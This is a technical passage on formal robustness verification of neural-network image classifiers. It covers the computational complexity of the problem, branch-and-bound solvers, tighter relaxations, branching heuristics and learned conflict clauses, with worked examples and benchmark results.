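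DeepGame gives useful information before it has searched the whole grid. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial image and gradually narrows the gap between them. Monte Carlo tree search lowers the upper limit by finding closer adversarial images. A* search goes through the grid in order of distance and raises the lower limit once it has ruled out everything closer. A* uses the Lipschitz constant to estimate how much further away an adversarial image must be.

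On one MNIST digit, a 4, the upper limit reached an L2 distance of 2.84, equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white. The lower limit reached 0.012, equivalent to changing a single pixel by three of its 255 brightness levels. The upper limit was still more than 200 times the lower one, and everything in between remained undecided. The limits are guaranteed to meet eventually, up to the error of the grid. A round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes, while rounds of A* took minutes at first and hours later on.

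DeepGame can also play the game with opposing players, to test whether restricting changes to one part of the picture would protect the classification. One player picks the feature group in which a misclassification is hardest to reach, and the other tries to reach it with the smallest change. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, divided into ten groups, three rounds of search showed that at least one group was robust at an L2 distance of 0.48, while beyond 1.75 changes to any of the groups could cause a misclassification. These limits are much closer together than those for the handwritten 4, but they apply only to changes within a single group.

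Wu and colleagues then divided the picture of the 4 into ten feature groups and repeated the search, allowing changes in two groups at first, then in more, up to all ten. The number of search rounds stayed the same, and the gap between the two limits widened each time more groups were allowed to change.

Lipschitz constants are easier to use when few numbers can vary. Durand and colleagues applied them to the way pixel values change as a camera moves, and used an ordinary verifier for the network itself. In their 2026 results, which covered camera rotations of up to 5 degrees, one MNIST network withstood roll in 61% of cases, sideways turns in 25%, and upward or downward tilt in 5%. Although each query had only one perturbation parameter, 47 of the tilt queries on a wide CIFAR-10 network timed out.

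## Why the cost grows exponentially with the number of features

Huang and colleagues call their verification process exponential in the number of features, which is true when the search covers every combination of changes. In their experiments, DLV avoided such a search by treating feature groups as independent, so the number of points it visited grew only in proportion to the number of groups.

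### Counting DLV's grid

DLV's grid has three values per selected neuron and therefore 3⁵ = 243 points per group of five, including the original.

| Images | Neurons selected | Points on the full grid | Groups | Points if each group is searched separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 150 | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 30 | 7,290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 3.6 × 10²³⁸ | 100 | 24,300 |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷⁷ | 200 | 48,600 |
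| ImageNet | 20,000 | about 10⁹⁵⁴² | 4,000 | 972,000 |

A computer that ran the MNIST network a billion times per second would need about 10⁵⁵ years to search the full grid, but searching the groups separately takes only a few thousand runs. Doubling the number of groups doubles the last column, while adding one neuron to every group triples it, so the exponent in this search is the size of a group. Huang and colleagues describe the same reduction for the general case, in which a problem of size 2^(d₁ + … + dₘ) becomes m problems of sizes 2^d₁ to 2^dₘ, where dᵢ is the number of dimensions in group i.

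The reduction in computation depends entirely on the assumption that the groups don't interact. Multi-path search in principle tries every order of the groups, and 30 groups have 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², possible orders.

### Changes that fail only together

As the two-pixel classifier showed, searching the groups one after another can miss a failure. In the next example, the order alone decides whether it does. Let a be the shift of a neuron in one group and b the shift of a neuron in another, each −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the margin between the predicted class and its rival is

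    m = 3 − a − max(0, −b) − 3 · max(0, a + b − 1)

The nine grid points then have these margins:

| | a = −1 | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| b = 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| b = −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The class changes only at a = 1, b = 1. A search that changes one group at a time, returning to the original after each change, finds no margin below 2. A search can instead keep the most damaging change from each group before moving on. If it starts with a, it keeps a = 1, then tries b = 1 and finds the failure. If it starts with b, it keeps b = −1, gets margins of 3, 2 and 1, and reports no failure. Multi-path search tries both orders, so it finds the failure.

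Even every order may not be enough, as a slightly different margin shows:

    m = 3 − max(0, −a) − max(0, −b) − 4 · max(0, a + b − 1)

The only failure is still at a = 1, b = 1, where the margin is −1, but the most damaging shift for each neuron on its own is now −1. Whichever group comes first, the search keeps the shift of −1 and never reaches the failure. With 30 groups, a search that follows this rule could try all 2.7 × 10³² orders and still miss a failure of this kind.

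Reliably finding a failure that depends on two groups requires testing them jointly. The 435 pairs of groups have 3¹⁰ points each, or about 26 million in total. Testing every set of three groups takes about 58 billion points. A failure might depend on all 30 groups, and ruling that out by enumeration requires testing all 3¹⁵⁰ points. The 2017 statement is therefore right about the search that a guarantee would need, though the search Huang and colleagues ran took much less computation.

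### Grid points, phases and linear regions

Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou split on ReLU phases instead of visiting grid points, so the count above doesn't apply to them. In the worst case, they check all 2ⁿ phase combinations of a network's n ReLUs, regardless of the number of input features.

Many of these combinations can't occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes phase along a straight line in the input plane. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so at most seven of the eight combinations for three ReLUs can occur. For 100 ReLUs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but 100 lines make at most 5,051 pieces. Each piece is a linear region, a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps its phase and the network reduces to one linear formula.

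A second hidden layer can cut each of these pieces again in the same way. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the number of regions at no more than the order of n^((l−1)d), where d is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons per hidden layer, and l the number of layers. They count the output as a layer, so l = 3 means two hidden layers. For n = 100 and l = 3, the formula and a more exact count of the cuts give these limits:

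| Inputs | n^((l−1)d) | Limit from counting the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10,201 |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The same network has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of phases, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. With 16 or more inputs, n^((l−1)d) exceeds that number and is no longer a useful limit. The number of ReLUs therefore sets the lower of the two limits when noise can change all 784 pixels of a digit. When one or two perturbation parameters control the whole image, the lower limit depends instead on the number of those parameters and the depth of the network.

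Linear regions also provide a simple complete verifier. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that cuts the input space layer by layer, discards the empty pieces, and solves a linear problem on each remaining region. Its running time is n^((l−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the query. For a fixed depth l and a small, fixed number of inputs d, the running time therefore grows only polynomially with the network's width n.

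### Translating a logic problem into a classifier

A cleverer algorithm might avoid going through the cases one by one. The main evidence against a fast algorithm that works for every network comes from satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula becomes true. In the version known as 3SAT, the formula consists of clauses that each join three terms with "or":

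    (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

Setting A to true and B and C to false satisfies both clauses. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way to turn such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A term has the value x if it is a plain variable and 1 − x if it has a "not". A clause whose three terms have the values p, q and r needs four ReLUs:

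    s = ⅔ · [max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, r − ½)]
        − max(0, (p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

If all three terms are false, s is 0. If one is true, the first line gives ⅓ and the second gives 0. If two are true, s is ⅔ − ⅓, and if all three are true, s is 1 − ⅔. Every satisfied clause therefore adds exactly ⅓.

Pixels can also be grey, which has no meaning in the formula. If all three terms are ½, then s = −⅙, so in this case grey is worse than either extreme. Soltanalian proves that rounding every pixel to black or white never lowers the sum over all clauses. The highest possible sum is therefore a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once.

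For a formula with c clauses, let the margin of the predicted class be

    m = c/3 − ⅙ − (sum of all s)

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the corresponding image has a margin of −⅙. If none does, the margin is never below ⅙. A verifier that searches all images with pixels between 0 and 1 therefore returns SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and its counterexample contains the solution. For the formula above, the image (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample. An unsatisfiable formula needs only three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of placing the "nots". Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so the sum can't exceed 7/3 and the verifier must return UNSAT for a network of 32 ReLUs.

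Translations like this one show that verification is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check (here, by running the network on the image), and a fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Katz and colleagues published a proof that verification is NP-complete alongside Reluplex in 2017. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange showed that it remains NP-complete even for the simplest networks.

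NP-completeness alone doesn't imply exponential running time, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast algorithms. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that is also unproved, the hardest 3SAT formulas take time exponential in the number of variables. The translation above uses one pixel per variable, and the size of the network grows only polynomially. If the hypothesis is true, every complete verifier therefore needs time exponential in the number of input features on some networks. This supports the 2017 statement for input features and for any complete method, which Huang and colleagues did not prove.

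### Few inputs and many layers

In the 3SAT translation, each pixel has only two useful values, so a network with five inputs would be easy to check. Froese and colleagues show that an input can represent a choice among many more options. They start from a graph problem that is like forming a committee with one person from each of d departments, where all the members must know each other.

The network has one input per department, whose value selects a person from that department. Froese and colleagues number the people so that the sum of any two numbers identifies the pair. For example, if one department has the numbers 1 and 2 and another has 4 and 8, the four possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10. Groups of three ReLUs produce narrow spikes that add 1 to the output for each input that equals someone's number, and 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum belongs to two people who know each other.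 With five departments, the output reaches 5 + 10 = 15 only if there is a committee of five people, one from each department, who all know each other. Otherwise it stays at 14 or below. If each department has 100 people, these five inputs represent 10¹⁰ possible committees.

Froese and colleagues use this construction to show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no verification algorithm can reduce the exponent from a multiple of d to something that grows more slowly, such as √d, even for networks with one hidden layer. Going through the linear regions is therefore essentially optimal, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The theorem does not rule out improving that factor, which could be a huge gain in practice. Halving the exponent, for example, would reduce the 10²⁰ in the table to 10¹⁰.

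DeepGame uses Lipschitz constants to cover the inputs between its grid points, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard for a network with one hidden layer, and even approximating it within a fixed factor is NP-hard for a network with two. DeepGame needs only an upper bound on the constant, which is easier to obtain, but a loose bound requires a finer grid.

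Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input feature if the network may have any number of layers. Their network treats this input as a long number in which each digit selects one variable of a logical formula, so one feature can encode as many choices as the number has digits. The early layers extract the digits one after another, and the later layers evaluate the formula.

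### What this implies for fog

For a fixed photograph in uniform haze, the input to each first-layer neuron changes linearly with the haze level e, so the network effectively has one input, however many pixels the photograph has. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the haze range splits into at most 10,201 intervals on which the margin is linear, so checking the margin at both ends of every interval gives a complete proof. With ten such layers, the maximum rises to 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰ intervals.

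However, a haze query is unlikely to resemble the hard cases in the proof. To store 20 choices among 100 variables, the input has to distinguish 10⁴⁰ values, but single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. With whole-number pixel values, one can test every hazy version, whatever the depth of the network. The theorem rules out a fast general method for one real-valued input. A deep network might still make a solver time out on a haze query, even though the rounded problem is not hard.

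Fog that thickens with distance is a harder case, even though its density is also a single parameter. Narrow bands replace the exponential curve, and within them pixels at different distances can vary slightly and independently. The solver therefore searches a region with many dimensions, and the limit of 10,201 intervals no longer applies. The bands around pixel values in the camera-motion queries have the same effect, and some of those queries timed out with one parameter. Dividing the density range into shorter pieces narrows the bands but requires more queries.

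### Random noise in the weights

Proofs of hardness use networks with carefully chosen weights, and small random changes to those weights might destroy the structure that makes the networks hard to verify. The simplex method also takes exponential time on certain contrived problems. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why it performs well in practice by showing that slight random noise in a problem's numbers makes the expected time polynomial.

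Soltanalian argues that this doesn't carry over to complete verification. The model adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant of a network whose original values lie between −1 and 1. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every network with this noise added, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

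The proof has to ensure that the noise doesn't change the answer. In the translation above, a single unsatisfiable clause changes the margin by only ⅓, while the errors in the weights add up as the network grows. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or at most 90% can. Telling the two apart is also NP-hard. With the threshold halfway between them, a formula with c clauses has a safety margin of c/60 on each side, or about 0.017 per clause. The noise's estimated average effect is about 0.009 per clause. Both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin stays larger, and for formulas with at least 64 clauses the noise changes the answer with a probability below 0.04%.

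Soltanalian wrote this technical report alone and acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, so an independent check would be valuable. The clause construction is easy to confirm by hand, and it matched an independent solver on 18 random formulas. Extending the result to random noise depends on a longer probability argument. The theorem also covers only very small noise, so it doesn't show whether larger noise would make verification easier.

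### Hard networks and trained networks

All these theorems concern the hardest networks that someone could construct. A network trained to recognise digits isn't designed to encode a logic puzzle, and the proofs don't imply that it is typically hard to verify. Soltanalian says this explicitly and adds that efficient algorithms may exist for networks with special architectures, few neurons whose phase is undecided, or large margins from training. The ACAS Xu proofs, for instance, needed far fewer case splits than the worst case allows.

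If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network. A verifier's speed on a particular kind of network and image change has to be measured.

### Changing a few pixels

For L0 queries, which let a few pixels take any value, the number of possible pixel choices can be compared with measured times. There are about 1.56 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Each choice gives a separate region in which those four pixels can vary freely. Allowing a fifth pixel multiplies the number of choices by 156. For a fixed number of changed pixels, the number of choices grows polynomially with the size of the image, but it grows very quickly with the number of pixels that may change.

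A verifier can consider all the choices of pixels at once instead of listing them. It computes a linear lower limit on the margin, works out how much each pixel could reduce it, and subtracts the four largest reductions. This is fast, but the limit is often too loose to prove robustness. Another approach checks larger sets of pixels that together contain every possible choice. For example, the sets ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six pairs of the pixels A, B, C and D. If the classifier is robust when all the pixels in each set can change, the verifier needs three checks instead of six.

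*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in a verifier that can require some of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen set and leave the others free. Suppose five pixels may change and the verifier fixes two of them. One successful check then covers all of the roughly 79 million choices for the other three. If the check fails, the verifier fixes a third pixel and tries again. It passes the case to an exact solver only when it has fixed all five. Before starting, it samples some cases to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest.

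Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, mostly on 100 images each and with a limit of 30 minutes per query. They compared FocusBranch with CoVerD+top-t-GP, the strongest earlier verifier for this kind of change. The totals below add up their results for the individual networks:

| Pixels that may change | Choices in a 28 × 28 image | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD+top-t-GP |
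|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 952 of 954 (99.8%) | 950 of 954 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 1.56 × 10¹⁰ | 839 of 849 (98.8%) | 782 of 849 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 641 of 740 (86.6%) | 375 of 740 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 367 of 646 (56.8%) | 131 of 646 (20.3%) |

These percentages leave out every image for which an attack had already found a counterexample within the limit, so they don't measure how robust the networks are. They also leave out the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network beyond three pixels, because both were already difficult at three. Each of the eight proofs for the largest network, which has 34,688 neurons, took 13 minutes on average. Part of FocusBranch's lead over the earlier verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, comes from hardware, because only FocusBranch can process many cases together on a graphics processor.

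On the smallest network, with 384 neurons, the average time for a proof was under 0.1 seconds for three pixels, 0.5 for four, 5.4 for five and 53.5 for six. Each additional pixel multiplied the time by about ten, while the number of ways to choose the pixels grew by a factor of 130 to 195. The averages include only completed proofs, and 12 of the 61 six-pixel queries remained unproved, so the true factor is higher, at least for six pixels. On this evidence, the time still grows exponentially with the number of changed pixels, but much more slowly than the number of ways to choose them.

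Training also affected how hard the queries were to prove. Deng and colleagues took an MNIST network with 1,000 neurons and trained it further to withstand changes to a few pixels. When six pixels could change, FocusBranch proved 13 of 59 queries on the original network and 29 of 60 on the retrained one. When four could change, it proved nearly all the queries, and the average time fell from 82 seconds on the original network to 30 on the retrained one. Both networks had the same number of neurons and pixel choices, so neither can explain the difference.

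## Reducing the number of cases the solver must examine

A solver needs a case split only for a ReLU that can change phase within the perturbation region, so the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a query is. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested the verifier α,β-CROWN on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and it decided every query, in two seconds on average. On a network with only 500 ReLUs, the verifier left half the queries undecided even with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

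Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a lower limit on the margin for the current case and discard the case if that limit is above zero. Otherwise they split it in two, usually by fixing one more ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, and repeat. Tighter limits let the verifier discard cases after fewer splits, so a user would start by tightening them.

### Bounds that settle a phase in advance

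Bound propagation computes limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer, from the input to the output. Take a neuron that receives

    z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4

and an original image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, so z = 0.7. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, z is smallest when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 0.2. It is largest at 0.7 and 0.2, which gives 1.2. The sum is positive everywhere in the region, so the solver can replace max(0, z) with z and never has to split on this neuron. A neuron like this is called stable.

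At a radius of 0.2, z ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, so the neuron is unstable and may double the number of cases. The absolute values of the weights add up to 5, so at radius ε, z can move by up to 5ε in either direction. This neuron therefore becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.14. Other neurons have different thresholds, so more of them become unstable as ε grows.

A whole-image change usually leaves the solver fewer cases to examine than independent pixel noise does. If every pixel brightens by b, z changes by 2b − 3b = −b, because the positive and negative weights partly cancel. Limiting the brightness change to 0.2 in either direction therefore keeps z between 0.5 and 0.9, so the neuron stays stable, although independent pixel noise with the same limit made it unstable.

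In later layers, interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too wide because it treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and two active neurons compute p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂ + 1. Both range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the next neuron receives p − q + 0.3, interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.7, so the neuron looks unstable. But x₁ cancels out, leaving 2x₂ − 0.7, which ranges only from 0.1 to 0.5. Modern verifiers avoid this by writing each neuron's bounds as linear expressions and substituting backwards to the pixels before inserting the pixel ranges.

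### Tighter relaxations

Substituting backwards requires linear expressions, and an unstable ReLU doesn't have one. The verifier therefore encloses the ReLU between straight lines, as Planet does. Such a relaxation allows every real value of the neuron and some impossible ones. If z ranges from l below zero to u above it, the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU with straight lines is a triangle:

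    h ≥ 0,     h ≥ z,     h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the neuron that ranges from −0.3 to 1.7, the last line becomes h ≤ 0.85(z + 0.3). At z = 0, the relaxation allows h to reach 0.255, although the true output is 0.

The classifier with the margin 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ shows how much such errors matter. Its two ReLUs receive z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, and the original image is (0.5, 0.5). At a radius of 0.1375, different relaxations give these lower limits on the margin:

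| Relaxation | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on h₁ and h₂ | −0.05 |
| A triangle for each ReLU | −0.0125 |
| A joint inequality, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.275 | 0.025 |

Only the joint inequality proves the region safe without a case split, and the bound it gives is the true minimum. The triangles fail because each describes one neuron without regard to the other. A verifier can find the joint inequality by computing the largest possible sum in each of the four phase combinations and keeping the largest of the four. This requires a small case analysis, but the resulting inequality holds throughout the search.

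Two neurons have only a few useful inequalities of this kind, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the group. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore applied the method to only two or three neurons at a time, chosen by a score, and only before the first split. They tested it in Marabou on 344 robustness queries about MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 301 of them, compared with 202 using its usual bounds. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons, so the total overstates the typical gain. When they generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, Marabou solved only 94 queries because computing the inequalities took too long.

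Liao and colleagues keep a few ReLUs exact and relax the rest. Their encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive:

    h ≥ 0,     h ≥ z,     h ≤ u·a,     h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints describe the ReLU exactly if a must be 0 or 1, but reduce to the triangle if a may be any number from 0 to 1. With K variables restricted to 0 or 1, the optimiser has at most 2ᴷ combinations to check for each neuron it bounds, instead of having to search over the phases of all the neurons at once. For the network with 500 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues kept about 48 ReLUs exact when bounding the second layer and as few as 6 when bounding the fifth.

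Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and uses the partly exact encoding on whatever remains. The table gives the share of 100 images for which each method found neither a proof nor a counterexample:

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 57% | 50% | 13% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 50% | 46% | 8% |
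| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 63% | 58% | 15% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 56% | 54% | 8% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 53% | 50% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28% | 20% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hybrid MILP took between 46 and 417 seconds per image on average on the six hard networks. An older variant of α,β-CROWN, which computes exact bounds for some neurons before it starts splitting, left 9% to 21% of images undecided on the four smallest MNIST networks. Much of the improvement on small networks therefore comes from exact intermediate bounds in general. The new selection of ReLUs matters most on the larger networks, which the older variant couldn't handle. Hybrid MILP is incomplete, since a query can stay undecided if the few exact ReLUs aren't enough.

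Whether a tighter relaxation reduces total solving time depends on the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) recommends the tightest available bounds for small networks with few inputs, where solving a linear problem for every neuron is practical. On a large network, it may be better to use bounds that are faster to compute and split more often.

### Choosing the next split

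When the bounds leave a case undecided, the choice of which ReLU to split on can determine whether one split is enough. In the two-pixel query at radius 0.1375, the split on h₂ described earlier completes the proof, but splitting on h₁ leaves the active half with the same lower limit as before, −0.0125. This happens even though z₁ and z₂ have ranges of equal width and z₁ is more evenly balanced around zero, which might suggest splitting on h₁.

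This is because the whole error comes from h₂ at the image where the triangles give their lowest margin, (0.6375, 0.3625). There, the relaxed value of h₁ is correct at 0.275, but that of h₂ is 0.0375 when its true output is 0. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) multiply each ReLU's relaxation error at a spurious counterexample like this one by the neuron's influence on the margin, then split on the ReLU with the highest product.

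They compared the rule with BaBSR, a standard method that uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8 with the rule. Half of the queries needed at most one branch under BaBSR, so the reduction came from a minority of hard ones. On a wide network, the rule was slightly better on the median query but averaged 52,884 branches to BaBSR's 33,533, because it did much worse on a few queries.

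A more expensive approach tries out splits before committing to one. α,β-CROWN's usual method, FSB, makes a shortlist of ReLUs and simulates one split on each. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues simulates two levels of splits, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects everything below it. In Marabou, it scores a split by the numbers of other ReLUs, a and b, that become stable in the two halves:

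    score = ab / (a + b + 1)

A split that makes nine ReLUs stable in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that makes five stable in each half scores about 2.3. The formula gives a higher score to even results because a half in which almost no ReLUs become stable is nearly as hard to solve as the original case.

In Marabou, lookahead solved 47 of 235 queries on a benchmark about patterns of neuron activity, while BaBSR solved 30. On four MNIST networks the proportional gain was much smaller, from 1,082 to 1,101 out of 2,000. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead was 15% to 24% faster on average than FSB at proofs that required branching across six image networks, and it added two proofs to the 411 that FSB had completed. The simulation saves time only on hard queries. One easy query took 2.48 seconds with lookahead instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

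A verifier can also split the input region. This works well for uniform haze, since ten rounds of halving divide the range of e into 1,024 pieces, each so narrow that far fewer ReLUs may remain unstable. It is impractical for pixel noise, because halving the range of one pixel leaves the other 783 ranges unchanged, and halving all 784 produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Li and colleagues therefore split only on ReLUs in their image experiments.

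### Learning from failed branches

As it searches, a verifier can record logical rules that connect the phases of different ReLUs. Suppose it has fixed the phases of four ReLUs, A to D, and the bounds rule out a counterexample. If fixing A and C as active was enough to cause the contradiction, the verifier can record that A and C are never both active in a counterexample. This rule, called a conflict clause, rules out a quarter of all phase combinations. A clause that listed all four phases would rule out only a sixteenth, so it is worth some effort to find which phases caused the contradiction.

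*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built around this method. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT picks a phase, applies its clauses to find other phases that must follow, and uses linear relaxations to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, it analyses the conflict, adds a clause and goes back to an earlier choice. It can also restart the search while keeping its clauses, which helps if the first few splits were poor.

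α,β-CROWN uses a similar idea in numerical form, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents. With the 0-or-1 variables from the exact encoding, the rule about A and C becomes a_A + a_C ≤ 1. The verifier can add this inequality to its relaxation everywhere, including in cases where it has not yet split on either neuron.

Conflict clauses become available only after a branch fails. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for rules before the search starts. Their program fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase and runs a quick bound computation. If one phase is impossible, the other holds for the whole search. If making one ReLU active forces another to be inactive, the program records that implication, and a SAT solver combines it with others. The implications also help shorten conflict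 clauses, because a phase that follows from the rest of a clause can be dropped.

The comparison used versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already learned from failed branches. On 251 MNIST queries, the method raised Marabou's UNSAT proofs from 102 to 137 and cut its timeouts from 122 to 85. On a language benchmark, however, Marabou found 575 counterexamples instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute this to a changed search order, which can by chance delay the case that contains a counterexample. In α,β-CROWN, the method added only one to four proofs on each of four image networks. On one of them, the average number of cases fell by 71% but the average time fell by only 10%, so the reduction in cases can overstate the time saved.

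A verifier can also reuse clauses from an earlier query when the region shrinks, but not when it grows. In the two-pixel classifier, no image within a radius of 0.2 is a counterexample with both ReLUs active, because that would require x₁ to be at least 0.75. The clause that rules out this case also holds at a radius of 0.1, since every image in the smaller region also lies in the larger one. It fails at 0.3, where (0.8, 0.6) is such a counterexample.

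In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this rule in binary searches for the largest safe radius around each of 1,000 MNIST images. Each query reused the clauses from earlier queries with larger radii. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of completed searches rose from 160 to 185. The runway study skipped queries whose answers it could infer from earlier ones, whereas with this method even a query that timed out can provide useful clauses for later queries. On spacecraft-docking queries, where the verifier repeatedly halved the input region after timeouts, reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

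*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses unfinished subproblems instead of clauses. It reports that this usually saves a lot of time but can slow the verifier down when too many subproblems have accumulated.

### Training for easier verification

Developers who can still change the network can train it to have more stable neurons. One way is to compute each neuron's limits during training and add a penalty when those limits lie on opposite sides of zero. At radius 0.2, the neuron z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4 ranges from −0.3 to 1.7. Raising its constant to 0.8 makes it stable, because z then ranges from 0.1 to 2.1.

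The penalty can reduce accuracy because a network needs its ReLUs to change phase between images. If every ReLU had the same phase on all images, the network would reduce to one linear formula. Training can avoid this by keeping each ReLU stable around each image while letting its phase differ from image to image, but the penalty still restricts which functions the network can learn.

The ResNet in Liao and colleagues' table shows how severe the loss of accuracy can be. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for every correctly classified image on which an attack hadn't already succeeded. But the network classified only 29% of the images correctly, so those proofs covered just 25%. CNN-B-Adv classified 78% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 42%. The comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a network easy to verify, because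 the ResNet had to withstand changes of 8/255 and CNN-B-Adv only 2/255, and training a network to resist larger changes also reduces accuracy. Anyone who has to verify a finished network without its training data also can't retrain it.

### Signs that the search is failing

All these measures reduce the number of cases on many real queries, but the worst case stays exponential. Whether a particular search finishes depends largely on how often a split closes one of its halves. If bounds close 60% of the new cases at each level of the tree, every 10 open cases produce 20 new ones, of which 8 stay open, and the number shrinks until the search ends. If bounds close only 40%, 12 stay open, and the number grows by a fifth per level. At that rate, one case becomes about 9,100 after 50 levels. The rate isn't constant in real searches, but the example shows why a small improvement in bounds can let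 a solver quickly finish a proof that would otherwise time out.

If the number of open cases keeps rising, the solver may not finish in a reasonable time. This number is a poor measure of progress in a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, because the list of open cases stays short even when the tree is enormous. The share of new cases that close is more informative for that kind of search.

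Another useful indicator is the lower limit on the margin. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines this limit for the whole query as the lowest limit among the remaining cases. If it stays well below zero after thousands of splits, the relaxation is still too loose somewhere, and the splits aren't tightening it there. For example, splitting the two-pixel query on h₁ left the limit at −0.0125. Other bad signs are splits that make hardly any other ReLUs stable and a verifier that keeps learning long clauses that rarely exclude anything.

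More time helps little at that stage. Raising the limit from 10 seconds to 2,000 lets the solver examine 200 times as many cases, but if the number of cases doubles at every level, it gets through fewer than eight more levels. On the MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN left 58% of the images undecided after 30 seconds and the same share with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Switching to the partly exact encoding after 10 seconds left 15% undecided and took 61 seconds per image on average.

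## Running the search on many processors, and how far it reaches

Huang and colleagues wrote in the conclusion of the DLV paper that parallelisation could significantly improve their method's performance and scalability, but they reported no parallel run. How much it would help depends on the search. In DLV's full grid search, adding one neuron triples the work, while doubling the number of processors at best halves the time.

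### Which parts can run at the same time

The work is easiest to divide by image. Each image has its own query, and the queries are independent, so 100 machines can work through 100 images in the time the hardest one takes. The hardest image still takes as long as it would on a single machine.

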